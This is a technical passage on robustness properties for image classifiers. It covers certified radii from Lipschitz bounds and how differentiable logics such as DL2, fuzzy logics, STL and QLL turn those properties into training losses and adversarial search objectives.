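This version measures how fast two logits move apart, so raising both equally has no effect on it. If each logit has a Lipschitz constant of L, the denominator is at most 2L, and the simpler formula follows. Hein and Andriushchenko also took the maximum over a small ball, since a good classifier should be nearly constant in most places and change sharply between classes, and a global constant would reflect only the sharp changes. In their experiments, the local constants were up to eight times smaller than those from global bounds. For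 linear classifiers, the radius is exact. But the theorem requires a differentiable network, and they worked out the bound only for networks with one hidden layer and a smoothed ReLU.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, removed the need for gradients by proving that if the margin at x̂ is at least √2L‖x′ − x̂‖₂, the margin at x′ is at least zero. L can be any upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so the theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth. A second version multiplies a bound on the Lipschitz constant of all layers except the last by the distance between the last layer's weight vectors for the two classes, which recovers some of the benefit of comparing classes in pairs.

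*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) gives the radius for L2 and L∞. Brau and colleagues state the theorem for every Lp norm, with a factor of 2^(1/q) in the denominator, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor is 2 for L∞, √2 for L2 and 1 for L1. These theorems assume a Lipschitz bound for all pairs of points, but the proof only uses the bound between x′ and x̂, so LR is sufficient within its own ball.

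Brau and colleagues stress that a certified prediction is stable but not necessarily correct. The formula uses whichever class scores highest, so a network that confidently predicts the wrong class still gets a large radius. CR also requires the highest-scoring class to match the label in the dataset.

The theorems of Hein and Andriushchenko and of Brau and colleagues include inputs exactly at the certified radius. Two scores can tie there, as they do for network A at x = −0.125, so a strict inequality is safer. Tobler and colleagues found that a certifier published by Leino and colleagues accepted any output whose scores were all equal, at any ε, although the margin and the true radius are both zero in that case. They used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 networks, and an attacker could do the same.

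A second flaw in the same certifier shows what happens when its estimate of L is too small. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This hardly affects the network's true Lipschitz constant, but the certifier computed a far smaller one. It reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to L2 changes of up to 1.58. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. The theorem guarantees robustness only when the certifier uses a true upper bound on L, not an estimate that is usually about right.

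A valid bound on the Lipschitz constant L can be far too large, which makes the certified radius small. For an ordinarily trained convolutional network, Tsuzuku and colleagues computed a bound about 40 times the estimated global constant, which was only 1.13 times the local one. The smallest successful perturbation they found was about 1.8 times the radius based on the local constant. Nearly all of the gap between the certified radius and that perturbation therefore came from calculating L rather than from the theorem.

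Changing the input norm weakens a guarantee more. To cover L∞ changes to an MNIST image, one has to divide the certified L2 radius by 28. The median L2 radius of 1.02 that Tsuzuku and colleagues reached by training for a small Lipschitz constant corresponds to only 0.036 in L∞.

### Implications and their conditions

In the table, m is the number of classes and the margin is measured at x̂. A row that does not specify logits or probabilities holds for either, as long as the same type of score is used throughout.

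| Property that holds | Condition | Property that follows |
|---|---|---|
| LR(ε, L) | None | SR(ε, εL) |
| SR(ε, δ) | None | No LR(ε, L) with L calculated from ε and δ; only inputs closer than δ/L can violate LR |
| SR(ε, δ) on logits | None | SR(ε, δ/2) on probabilities |
| SCR(ε, η) on probabilities | η at least 0.5 | CR(ε) |
| SCR(ε, η) on logits | Any η | CR(ε) does not follow |
| CR(ε) | None | SCR(ε, 1/m) on probabilities; no SCR on logits |
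| SR(ε, δ) | Margin above 2δ (L∞ output distance) or √2δ (L2) | CR(ε) |
| LR(ε, L) | Margin above 2Lε (L∞ output distance) or √2Lε (L2) | CR(ε) |
| SR(ε, δ) | Correct class's score at x̂ above η + δ | SCR(ε, η) |
| SCR(ε, η) on probabilities | None | SR(ε, 1 − η) in L∞, or SR(ε, √2(1 − η)) in L2, on probabilities |
| CR(ε) | None | SR(ε, 1 − 1/m) in L∞ on probabilities; no SR on logits |
| CR(ε) or SCR(ε, η) | Any margin | No LR(ε, L) with L calculated from ε, η and the margin |

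## How does each property become a training loss, and what gradient reaches the weights?

A robustness property either holds or fails, and gradient descent can't use a yes or a no. It needs a number that falls as the network gets closer to satisfying the property. Suppose the inner search has already found an input x′, which stays fixed while the weights change. If the loss depends only on the logits at x′, the chain rule gives its weight gradient as

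J(x′)ᵀ g

where g contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, and J(x′) contains the derivative of each logit at x′ with respect to each weight. J comes from the network and g from the property. Two losses with the same g at the same x′ therefore move the weights in exactly the same way, however different their formulas look.

### The rules of DL2

Fischer and colleagues build the constraint loss from a few rules:

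- t ≤ t′ becomes max(t − t′, 0).
- t ≠ t′ becomes a positive constant ξ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses.
- "A or B" becomes their product.

They prove that the resulting loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. A strict inequality t < t′ is treated as "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′", and the t ≠ t′ part adds ξ to the loss when t = t′ but contributes no gradient. There is no rule for "not", so one first rewrites the formula to remove it, turning "not t ≤ t′" into t′ < t.

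The first rule produces a hinge, which is zero when the inequality holds and increases with slope 1 as the violation grows. Only the ACAS Xu property needs "or", because it requires at least one of four comparisons to hold. The "or" becomes a product of four hinges, which is zero when any one of them is zero. The loss omits the condition that x′ lies in the ε-ball because PGD enforces it by projection.

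### Output-distance and Lipschitz robustness

The first rule turns SR and LR into

SR: max(0, ‖f(x′) − f(x̂)‖ − δ)

LR: max(0, ‖f(x′) − f(x̂)‖ − L‖x′ − x̂‖)

The limit in SR is a constant. The limit in LR depends on the two inputs but not on the weights, so it too disappears when we differentiate with respect to the weights. Let u be the derivative of the norm, which for L2 is the output change divided by its own length. Whenever the output change exceeds the limit, both losses have the gradient

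J(x′)ᵀu − J(x̂)ᵀu

and otherwise the gradient is zero. LR training therefore differs from SR training in when the loss switches on and in which x′ the search finds, but when both losses are active at the same x′, their gradients are identical.

Network A shows this with numbers. Write it as z = b + wx, with b = 1, w = 8 and x̂ = 0, and set δ = 0.6 and L = 5:

| x′ | Change in z | SR loss | LR loss | SR gradient for w | LR gradient for w |
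|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |

At x′ = 0.1, SR and LR give different losses but the same gradient. Both reduce the slope w and leave the bias b unchanged, because b shifts both outputs equally. SR stops reducing w at 6, and LR stops at 5. At x′ = 0.05, only LR is active.

Casadio and colleagues set an LR limit at least ten times as strict as their SR limit. With these settings, an output change of 5 produces a gradient under LR but none under SR. Comparing their two networks therefore partly means comparing a strict limit with a loose one.

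The gradients are identical only if both properties are written as above. Dividing both sides of the LR inequality by ‖x′ − x̂‖ gives an equivalent property, but the gradient of its hinge is ten times as large when x′ is 0.1 away from x̂. Other logics also change the size. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, tested fuzzy logics, in which a formula has a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and the loss is 1 minus that degree. When t ≤ t′ fails, their fuzzy loss is

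(t − t′) / (|t| + |t′|)

This loss treats 21 ≤ 20 as violated as badly as 21,000 ≤ 20,000, whereas DL2 treats the second violation as a thousand times worse. When t and t′ are positive, the slope of this loss in t is 2t′/(t + t′)². For network A at x′ = 0.1, the slope is 0.61 under SR and 0.59 under LR, while DL2's slope is 1 in both cases. For a single image, the gradient still points in the same direction as DL2's.

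The size matters when a batch contains many images. With a limit of 0.1, the fuzzy slope is 5 for an output change just above the limit and 0.2 for a change of 0.9, so images that almost satisfy SR count 25 times as much as the worst ones. DL2 counts them equally. This may explain part of what Flinkow and colleagues found when they trained for SR with δ = 0.1 on probabilities:

| Dataset and ε | Training | Accuracy | Constraint security |
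|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.02% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | DL2 | 93.0% | 80.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Fuzzy | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.02% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | DL2 | 79.2% | 58.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | Fuzzy | 75.2% | 86.9% |

The fuzzy loss gave more security and less accuracy on both datasets. Concentrating on the images closest to the limit quickly raises the number that pass.

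The output norm also affects the gradient. Under L∞, u is zero except at the logit that changes most. Suppose three logits change by 0.30, −0.25 and −0.05, and δ is 0.1. The hinge on the norm is 0.30 − 0.1 = 0.20, and only the first logit gets a gradient. Fischer and colleagues had the same problem when they used DL2 to search for inputs, so they replaced the single L∞ inequality with one inequality per entry. Doing the same for SR gives a loss of 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, and the first two logits get a gradient.

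### The gradient through the unaltered input

The gradient includes the term −J(x̂)ᵀu because f(x̂) also depends on the weights. Suppose a three-class network has logits of (3, 2, 1.5) at x̂ and (1, 2, 1.5) at x′, and the first class is correct. The output has changed by (−2, 0, 0), so u = (−1, 0, 0). A gradient step raises the first logit at x′ and lowers it at x̂, since each change brings the outputs closer together.

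Lowering the correct logit at the clean image x̂ works against the prediction loss. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to this logit, the first, is −0.37, and SR adds +1 times its weight β. With β = 0.2 the total is −0.17, so gradient descent still raises the logit. With β = 0.5 the total is +0.13, and training makes the network less confident on an image it classifies correctly. SR does not depend on the label, so only the prediction loss penalizes a network that gives the same output everywhere.

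One could try to avoid this by treating f(x̂) as a constant, which in software means blocking the gradient there. Flinkow and colleagues do not do this in the LR code they printed in 2025, which computes both outputs in the ordinary way. Blocking can in fact make the violation worse. Move network A one unit to the right, so that z = −7 + 8x, x̂ = 1 and x′ = 0.9. The outputs are 1 and 0.2, and the SR loss is

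(b + w) − (b + 0.9w) − δ = 0.1w − δ

The full gradient is 0.1 for w and 0 for b, so a step of size 0.1 reduces w from 8 to 7.99 and the gap from 0.8 to 0.799. If we instead treat f(x̂) as the constant 1, the loss becomes 1 − (b + 0.9w) − δ, with a gradient of −0.9 for w and −1 for b. The same step size then raises w to 8.09. This raises the output at x′ towards 1, as intended, but it raises the output at x̂ even more, so the gap grows to 0.809.

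In a deep network, J(x′) and J(x̂) are usually similar when the perturbation is small. Their common part cancels in the full gradient but remains in the blocked gradient, which therefore mostly changes the weights in ways that move both outputs together. A small enough step along a nonzero full gradient always reduces the violation at x′, but a step along the blocked gradient may not. The older version of SR, which compares f(x′) with the label, avoids this problem because the label doesn't depend on the weights.

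### Why arg max gives no gradient

CR requires arg max f(x′) = c. In the three-class example, arg max at x′ returns class 2. Raising the first logit from 1 to 1.1 doesn't change that, and neither does any other small change, so the derivative is zero. At an exact tie for the largest logit, the answer jumps and the derivative doesn't exist. A loss of 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one has the same problem.

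*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) concludes that CR cannot be a constraint loss in DL2 because arg max is not differentiable. In the paper's summary table, CR is the only one of the four properties without a loss function. Flinkow and colleagues made the same point in 2024 and trained for SR instead.

The premise is correct but the conclusion doesn't follow. CR only requires that no other class score as high as c, and one can state this without computing arg max:

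z₁ < z_c and z₂ < z_c and so on, for every class other than c

Fischer and colleagues had already done so in 2019. DL2 includes a query language for finding inputs with given properties, and in it "the class is y" is shorthand for this conjunction. They implemented it on logits, since probabilities caused numerical problems. Under the DL2 rules it becomes

Σ max(0, zᵢ − z_c), summed over every class i other than c

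plus ξ for each tie. This is an ordinary loss, with a useful gradient whenever the prediction is wrong.

They had also trained on comparisons of this kind. One CIFAR-10 constraint required that, throughout the ε-ball around an image of a car, the logit for "truck" exceed the logit for "dog" by at least 1, with similar requirements for four other classes. Training raised the share of images for which their attack found no violation from 50.5% to 99.4%, while accuracy fell from 91.9% to 89.0%. CR can be trained the same way, with more comparisons per image. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues trained on the full CR conjunction, using DL2 and six other logics.

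Casadio and colleagues thought CR had no loss, so they used data augmentation as a substitute for CR training. The poor performance they found is therefore evidence about augmentation, but only weak evidence about training on a CR loss.

### Six losses on the same logits

Several losses can replace arg max, and their gradients with respect to the logits differ. The table reuses the three-class example, with the first class correct. CR fails at the logits (1, 2, 1.5) and holds at (3, 2, 1.5).

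| Loss | Value at (1, 2, 1.5) | Gradient g | Value at (3, 2, 1.5) | Gradient g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of hinges (DL2) | 1.5 | (−2, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Largest difference zᵢ − z_c | 1 | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Log-sum-exp of the differences | 1.47 | (−1, 0.62, 0.38) | −0.53 | (−1, 0.62, 0.38) |
| SCR hinge, logit above 0.7 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| SCR hinge, log-probability above log 0.52 | 1.03 | (−0.81, 0.51, 0.31) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
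| Cross-entropy | 1.68 | (−0.81, 0.51, 0.31) | 0.46 | (−0.37, 0.23, 0.14) |

A negative entry means that gradient descent raises the logit. The sum of hinges gives an equal gradient to every class that scores above the correct one, and the correct class's entry becomes more negative with each such class, reaching as low as −9 with ten classes. The largest difference gives a gradient only to the correct class and its top rival. Class 3 also scores above the correct class here, but it gets no gradient until class 2's logit has fallen to its level.

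Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum:

(1/p) · log Σ exp(p(zᵢ − z_c))

The table uses p = 1. Each rival's share of the gradient depends on its score, and a larger p shifts more of the gradient to the top rival. With p = 5, the shares would be 0.92 and 0.08. For n rivals, the log-sum-exp value exceeds the true maximum by at most log(n)/p. Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), introduced in 2026, uses log-sum-exp as its "and".

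The SCR loss on the logit is zero at both points, even though the first is misclassified, because a logit of 1 is already above the threshold. With a threshold of 2, its gradient there would be (−1, 0, 0), which raises the correct logit but doesn't lower the others. The other SCR loss, a hinge on the log-probability, has the same gradient as cross-entropy until the correct class's probability reaches 0.52, and zero gradient after that. A hinge on the probability would multiply the cross-entropy gradient by the probability, which is 0.19 here. An image whose correct class had a probability of 0.001 would then have almost no influence on training, even though it violates SCR more than nearly any other image.

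*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* cites a theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no version of "and" can meet all three of these requirements: respond to an improvement in either part, leave "A and A" equal to A, and give the same result however one groups three or more parts. The maximum fails the first requirement. The sum fails the second, since repeating a comparison doubles its loss, and log-sum-exp fails it by log(2)/p. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up the third when they designed a logic for Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a language for requirements on signals over time. The "and" in their logic is a weighted combination in which the worst comparison counts most.

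Fuzzy logics give other versions, some of which have zero gradient even when the property is not fully satisfied. The Łukasiewicz "and" adds the degrees of truth of n comparisons, subtracts n − 1, and replaces a negative result with 0. Suppose a ten-class network satisfies each of the nine comparisons in CR to degree 0.8. The sum is 7.2 and subtracting 8 gives −0.8, so the degree of truth and its gradient are both zero. Multiplying the degrees instead gives a degree of truth of 0.13, but the derivative with respect to each comparison is only 0.17.

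### After the property holds

Once the prediction at x′ is right, the DL2 loss has zero gradient. The same is true of fuzzy comparisons, because their degree of truth can't rise above 1. This is reasonable in that x′ no longer violates the property, but the network may satisfy it by only a small margin, and a weight update for other images can easily undo that. The search may also have missed a worse input nearby.

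STL and QLL avoid the flat region by omitting the cut-off at zero. Their loss for the constraint t ≤ t′ is t − t′, which is negative when the inequality holds strictly and has the same slope whether or not it holds. For SCR on logits, the loss is η − f(x′)_c.

SCR makes a clean test of the cut-off because it involves a single comparison and no "and". Flinkow and colleagues trained for it with thresholds of 0.7 on MNIST (ε = 0.1) and 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST (ε = 0.2). They then attacked every network using the loss without the cut-off, which finds violations that an attack on DL2's own loss misses:

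| Training | MNIST security | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST security | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.3% | 97.6% | 1.5% | 87.4% |
| DL2 | 62.7% | 97.6% | 39.4% | 87.0% |
| STL or QLL | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 86.7% |

STL and QLL gave identical results, as expected, since their losses are identical. Removing the cut-off clearly helped, but it changes both the inner search and the weight gradient, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

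Removing the cut-off, which is the flat part of the hinge, also has a drawback that these figures don't show, because the thresholds no longer affect the weight gradient at a given x′. The derivative of η − f(x′)_c doesn't depend on η, so training for a threshold of 0.7 is the same as training for a threshold of 70. The SR loss pushes the output change towards zero whatever δ is, and SR and LR have the same weight gradient at every x′, whether or not either property holds. L then only influences which x′ the search finds.

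Training can easily keep lowering an SCR loss on logits by raising the last layer's biases. For each image, the loss pushes up the bias of the correct class, so when the classes are equally common, all the biases rise together. Cross-entropy doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount, so nothing opposes this drift. This may be why the networks reached 100% with almost no drop in accuracy. If so, they have learned to output larger logits, which doesn't necessarily make their predictions more stable.

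A hinge loss with offset m penalizes the network unless the correct logit z_c beats every other logit by at least m. The loss is Σ max(0, zᵢ − z_c + m), summed over the incorrect classes i, and its gradient is nonzero until every margin reaches m, then zero. The constraint on trucks and dogs worked this way, with m = 1.

The QLL loss for CR behaves differently from the QLL loss for SCR. The formula of Flinkow and colleagues compares c with every class, including itself. The difference z_c − z_c is always 0, so it adds 1 inside the logarithm:

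(1/p) · log(1 + Σ exp(p(zᵢ − z_c)))

With p = 1, this loss is exactly cross-entropy, which is always positive and has a gradient that shrinks as the margin grows. With p = 5, the value used for CR, the gradient entry for the correct logit is −0.99 at logits (1, 2, 1.5) and −0.007 at (3, 2, 1.5), and the gradient never reaches zero. The STL version had to omit the comparison of c with itself. That comparison is always zero, so it would be the worst one whenever the prediction was right, and the STL "and" is defined as zero when its worst comparison is zero.

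Because of the extra 1, the sum in the logarithm is at least 2 whenever a rival ties with or beats the correct class, so the loss is at least log(2)/p. An average loss of 0.01 with p = 5 therefore means that at most 7.2% of the inputs tested violate CR. The same average under DL2 gives no such limit, because every input could violate CR by 0.01. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* criticizes DL2 because its guarantee applies only when the loss is exactly zero, which training practically never reaches.

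When Flinkow and colleagues trained for CR on MNIST with ε = 0.2, an attack using the QLL loss found no violation around 67.7% of test images for the QLL network and 23.1% for the DL2 network. DL2's figure had a standard deviation of 20 points across runs. The figure was 0% for ordinary training and at most 0.3% for each of the four fuzzy logics. Accuracy was 96.1% with QLL, 97.1% with DL2 and 97.6% with ordinary training. CR can serve as a constraint loss, but how well it works depends largely on how the logic translates "and" and comparisons. A gradient that vanishes once the constraint is satisfied can't fully explain the fuzzy logics' poor results, because DL2's gradient vanishes too and DL2 did much better.

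### Setting the weight of the constraint loss

The weight β scales each of these gradients relative to the gradient of the prediction loss. Fischer and colleagues set it by hand for each constraint. In their experiments on fully labelled images, it ranged from 0.01, for a constraint on the outputs along a line between two images, to 0.2, for cases including SCR on MNIST. Casadio and colleagues used a single weight for SR, LR and SCR.

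A fixed weight does not give different losses equal influence. For ten classes, the sum of hinges can produce a gradient on the correct logit nine times as large as the largest difference does, and dividing the LR inequality by the input distance can multiply its gradient by ten. An experiment that compares two properties at the same β may therefore be comparing two strengths of training. Flinkow and colleagues faced this problem in an earlier comparison of logics, where they chose weights by grid search. This was slow and unlikely to find the best weight for each logic, so in 2024 they switched to GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training. It penalises gradients that are too large or too small relative to each other, so that the two losses improve at similar rates.

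In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues used a simpler rule inspired by GradNorm:

β = 0.5 · ‖∇θ L‖ / ‖∇θ L꜀‖

Here L is the prediction loss and L꜀ is the constraint loss. The weighted constraint gradient is always half as long as the prediction gradient, so multiplying the constraint loss by any constant has no effect. Only the direction of its gradient and the relative influence of the images within a batch matter.

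Once most images satisfy the property, the constraint gradient under QLL becomes tiny, and this rule scales it back up to half the length of the prediction gradient. Under DL2, only images that still violate the property contribute, so if only one image in a batch of 512 violates it, that image supplies the entire constraint term. If no image violates it, the formula divides by zero, and an implementation has to skip the constraint for that batch or add a small number to the denominator.

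## How does each property change the search for a worst-case input?

The weight gradients above are for a fixed x′. In training, the inner search must first find x′, which PGD does by following a gradient with respect to the pixels. Each property has its own input gradient, so searches on the same network and image can end at different inputs. For SR and LR, the search can also fail to leave the data point, stall where the loss is flat, or miss violations close to x̂.

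### The gradient that PGD follows

Let D(x′) contain the derivative of each logit with respect to each pixel at x′. If an objective depends only on the logits at x′, its input gradient is D(x′)ᵀg, where g is again its derivative with respect to the logits. Without a cut-off at zero, PGD maximises these objectives:

| Property | Objective | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| CR | zᵢ − z_c for the highest-scoring rival i | D(x′)ᵀ(eᵢ − e_c) |
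| SCR on logits | η − z_c | −D(x′)ᵀe_c |
| SR | ‖f(x′) − f(x̂)‖ − δ | D(x′)ᵀu |
| LR | ‖f(x′) − f(x̂)‖ − L‖x′ − x̂‖ | D(x′)ᵀu − Lv |

Here eᵢ has a 1 for class i and 0 elsewhere, and u is the derivative of the output norm, as before. The vector v is the derivative of the input norm, which for L2 is the input change divided by its length. The thresholds η and δ are constants, so their derivatives are zero.

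The LR search has an extra term that pulls x′ back towards x̂ with strength L, because the input distance in LR depends on the pixels. This distance has no effect on the weight gradient.

Suppose a network has two pixels, and a and b are their changes, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The correct class has the logit 3 + 5a and the other class has 2 + 4a + 6b. Starting with b = 0 for SCR, the searches end here:

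| Search | a, b | Correct logit | Other logit | Output change (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | −0.1, 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| SCR | −0.1, 0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| SR | 0.1, 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.12 |
| SR, other solution | −0.1, −0.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.12 |

The CR search reduces the margin from 1 to 0.3. The SCR search never changes b, because b affects only the rival. The SR search has two equally good solutions, one of which increases the margin to 1.5. Training on that input would reduce the output change but do little for an image close to a class boundary.

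For network D, where z = 1 + 50|x|, the output is least confident at x̂. A CR search that starts anywhere else therefore moves to x̂, while an SR search moves to the edge of the ball.

The SR and LR searches don't need a label, so they work on unlabelled images. Virtual adversarial training relies on this. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output distribution, measured by KL divergence, and then trains the network to reduce that change. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), which introduced the method, shows that replacing the KL term with the log-probability of the correct label gives ordinary adversarial training. According to the documentation of an attack library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the method is meant to produce training inputs that make the network's output smoother, not images that the network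 misclassifies.

### Leaving the data point

A CR or SCR search can usually start at x̂, as FGSM does, because the logits have a nonzero gradient there. An SR search can't, because the output distance is at its minimum of zero at x̂, so the squared distance and the KL divergence both have zero gradient. The plain norm has no derivative there because it has a kink, like |x| at 0. Software returns either zero or an invalid number for that derivative, depending on how it computes the norm. The LR search has the same problem.

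The simplest solution is to start the search from a random point. *A Framework for Property-driven Machine Learning in PyTorch* (Flinkow, 2025) describes how property-driven-ml, an open-source package for training on logical constraints, draws a random point from the allowed region and runs PGD from there.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, used second-order information instead. Write r for the input change x′ − x̂. Near x̂, the KL divergence is approximately

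½ rᵀHr

where H contains its second derivatives at r = 0. For KL divergence on softmax outputs, H = Dᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)D, which combines the input derivatives with the softmax derivative from earlier. Within an L2 ball of radius ε, the approximation is largest when r has length ε and points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.

For an MNIST image, H has 784 × 784 entries, and power iteration finds the eigenvector without computing them. It starts from a random direction d of length 1 and repeats

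d ← Hd / ‖Hd‖

Each multiplication by H stretches d most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so d turns towards that eigenvector. Since the gradient is zero at x̂, dividing the gradient at x̂ + ξd by a small ξ gives approximately Hd. Miyato and colleagues used ξ = 10⁻⁶. Each iteration therefore takes one backpropagation, and the search finishes with a single step of length ε along d.

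One iteration can be enough when one eigenvalue is much larger than the others. Suppose H has eigenvalues 25 and 1, and the random start has components 0.6 and 0.8 along the two eigenvectors, so it is 53° from the dominant one. One iteration multiplies the start by H, which gives components 15 and 0.8 and reduces the angle to 3°. With 784 pixels, the random start has a much smaller component along the dominant eigenvector, so convergence may take longer. But Miyato and colleagues found no substantial benefit from further iterations.

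They also tested whether the search was worth the trouble by replacing it with a random direction of the same length:

| Task | Test error, random direction | Test error, power iteration |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 1,000 labels | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 18.56% | 14.87% |

Training with neither random directions nor power iteration gave an error of 1.11% on fully labelled MNIST. The paper's explanation is that random directions penalise the sum of all the eigenvalues, whereas power iteration concentrates on the largest. These are errors on clean images, so they show that the choice of direction matters for training, but they don't measure how well the networks resist attack.

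Under the second-order approximation, r and −r are equally bad, because both give the same value of rᵀHr. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) shows that, for a linear model with two classes, the two directions differ in KL divergence only from the third-order term on, and that for small steps the worse one lowers the probability of the more likely class.

In network A, the approximation gives a KL divergence of 0.13 at both ends of the interval, but the true values are 0.20 at x = −0.1 and 0.09 at x = 0.1. PGD doesn't use the approximation, but if it starts to the right of x̂, it climbs to x = 0.1 and stops there. Each random start has an even chance of doing this, so five starts all miss the higher value at x = −0.1 about 3% of the time. A CR search on the same network always moves left, toward x = −0.1.

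### Flat regions and the negated property

A gradient-based search also needs a nonzero gradient at its starting point. DL2's hinge loss for a constraint of the form t ≤ t′ has zero gradient wherever the constraint holds, so PGD does not move if it starts at such a point to maximise the loss.

Fischer and colleagues avoided this in DL2 by minimising the loss of "not φ" during the search. Apart from the constant for ties, that loss is max(t′ − t, 0), which has a nonzero slope while φ holds and becomes zero once φ fails. The search therefore moves towards a violation and stops at the first one it finds. The weight update then uses the loss of φ at that input.

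Stopping the search at the first violation is consistent with the stated goal of minimising the probability that a counterexample exists, because a slight violation counts as much as a large one. Adversarial training instead minimises the worst loss in the ball, and the first violation found may have a much lower loss than the worst.

For CR, negation turns the "and" over rival classes into an "or", so the sum of hinges becomes a product. At logits of (3, 2, 1.5), with the first class correct, the loss of "not φ" is

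(3 − 2) × (3 − 1.5) = 1.5

Its gradient with respect to the logits is (2.5, −1.5, −1). Minimising it lowers the correct logit and raises the other two, with more weight on the larger of them. The sum of hinges is zero at the same point and so is its gradient, which gives PGD no direction to move in.

Unlike DL2, the property-driven-ml package searches for a worst-case input by maximising the loss of φ. Flinkow and colleagues give this objective in their 2025 paper on the framework and had used it in their 2024 comparison of logics. With DL2 or fuzzy comparisons, this search depends on random starting points that already violate the property, so it weakens as such points become rarer during training.

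STL and QLL use the unclipped difference t − t′, which equals the loss of φ minus the loss of "not φ", so the search can move toward a violation and, after finding one, make it worse.

The 2026 experiments of Flinkow and colleagues show how much this matters. They measured how often MNIST networks satisfied a property on random samples, under an attack using the same logic as in training, and under an attack using QLL:

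| Property and training logic | Random samples | Attack with own logic | Attack with QLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, DL2 | 100% | 100% | 62.7% |
| CR, DL2 | 84.5% | 70.4% | 23.1% |
| CR, Gödel | 95.3% | 94.7% | 0.3% |
| CR, Łukasiewicz | 94.6% | 92.3% | 0.2% |
| CR, product | 95.3% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

For the three fuzzy logics, the attack that used the training logic did little better than random sampling, as one would expect if PGD rarely moved from its starting point. Since the inner search in training used the same loss, those networks probably trained on nearly random inputs. This explains their poor CR results more directly than the weight gradient alone.

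More restarts can partly make up for a flat loss. The 2026 experiments used two restarts of 20 steps for MNIST, whereas Flinkow and colleagues used up to 70 restarts in 2024. Their attack still found some violations of SR in a fuzzy-trained MNIST network that satisfied SR on every random sample.

The cut-off can't be the only problem, because attacks with STL, which has no cut-off, can also miss violations. In one Fashion-MNIST experiment, Flinkow and colleagues required the network to score every item of clothing higher as its own class than as any type of footwear, and vice versa. On a network trained with STL, an attack with STL found violations around only 0.2% of images, while an attack with QLL found them around 44%. The gradient of STL's "and" often points in a noticeably different direction from that of a true maximum, which may explain the gap.

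In *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025) proposed replacing the hinge with softplus, a smooth function whose basic form is log(1 + exp(t − t′)). They chose a function whose slope is always positive because a failed PGD search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. When t is 5 below t′, the slope is only 0.007, but this hardly affects PGD under L∞, which uses only the sign of the gradient and so takes a full step anyway.

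One experiment tested the idea on photographs of dice, where the network had to name the visible faces without ever predicting two opposite ones. Under attack, the network trained with DL2 satisfied this constraint for 37.7% of images, and the network trained with the smooth logic satisfied it for 100%. Marabou proved the property for 66 of 66 images with the smooth logic and for 0 of 49 with DL2. The smooth logic also smoothed "and" and "or", so softplus may explain only part of the improvement.

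### Violations well inside the ball

Network B violates LR only close to x̂, because its z falls from 1 to 0.5 by x = −0.01 and then stays there while the allowance keeps growing. With L = 10, the three possible objectives have these values:

| x′ | Output change | LR allowance | Clipped difference | Unclipped difference | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 5 |
| −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
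| −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50 |
| −0.005 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50 |

The quotient is the output change divided by the input change, and LR requires it to be at most L.

Suppose the search takes a full step to the left and lands at −0.1. The clipped difference is flat there, so PGD doesn't move and finds no violation. The unclipped difference increases towards x̂ with a slope of 10, because the output stays the same while the allowance shrinks. PGD then moves right to −0.01, where the violation is largest because any further right, the output change shrinks faster than the allowance.

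Maximizing the quotient also moves the search from −0.1 to −0.01, but from there to x̂ the quotient is constant at 50, so the search can stop anywhere in between. At x̂ itself the quotient is 0/0, so the code needs to enforce a minimum distance from x̂.

DL2 minimises the loss of "not φ". This also moves x′ inwards, but the search stops soon after x′ passes −0.05. At −0.045, for example, the violation is 0.05, an eighth of the largest violation.

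None of these objectives is reliable from every starting point. To the right of x̂, network B's output is constant, so the quotient is zero and gives PGD no gradient to follow. The unclipped difference there is −10x, which moves PGD back towards x̂, but PGD finds the violation only if a step happens to cross x̂.

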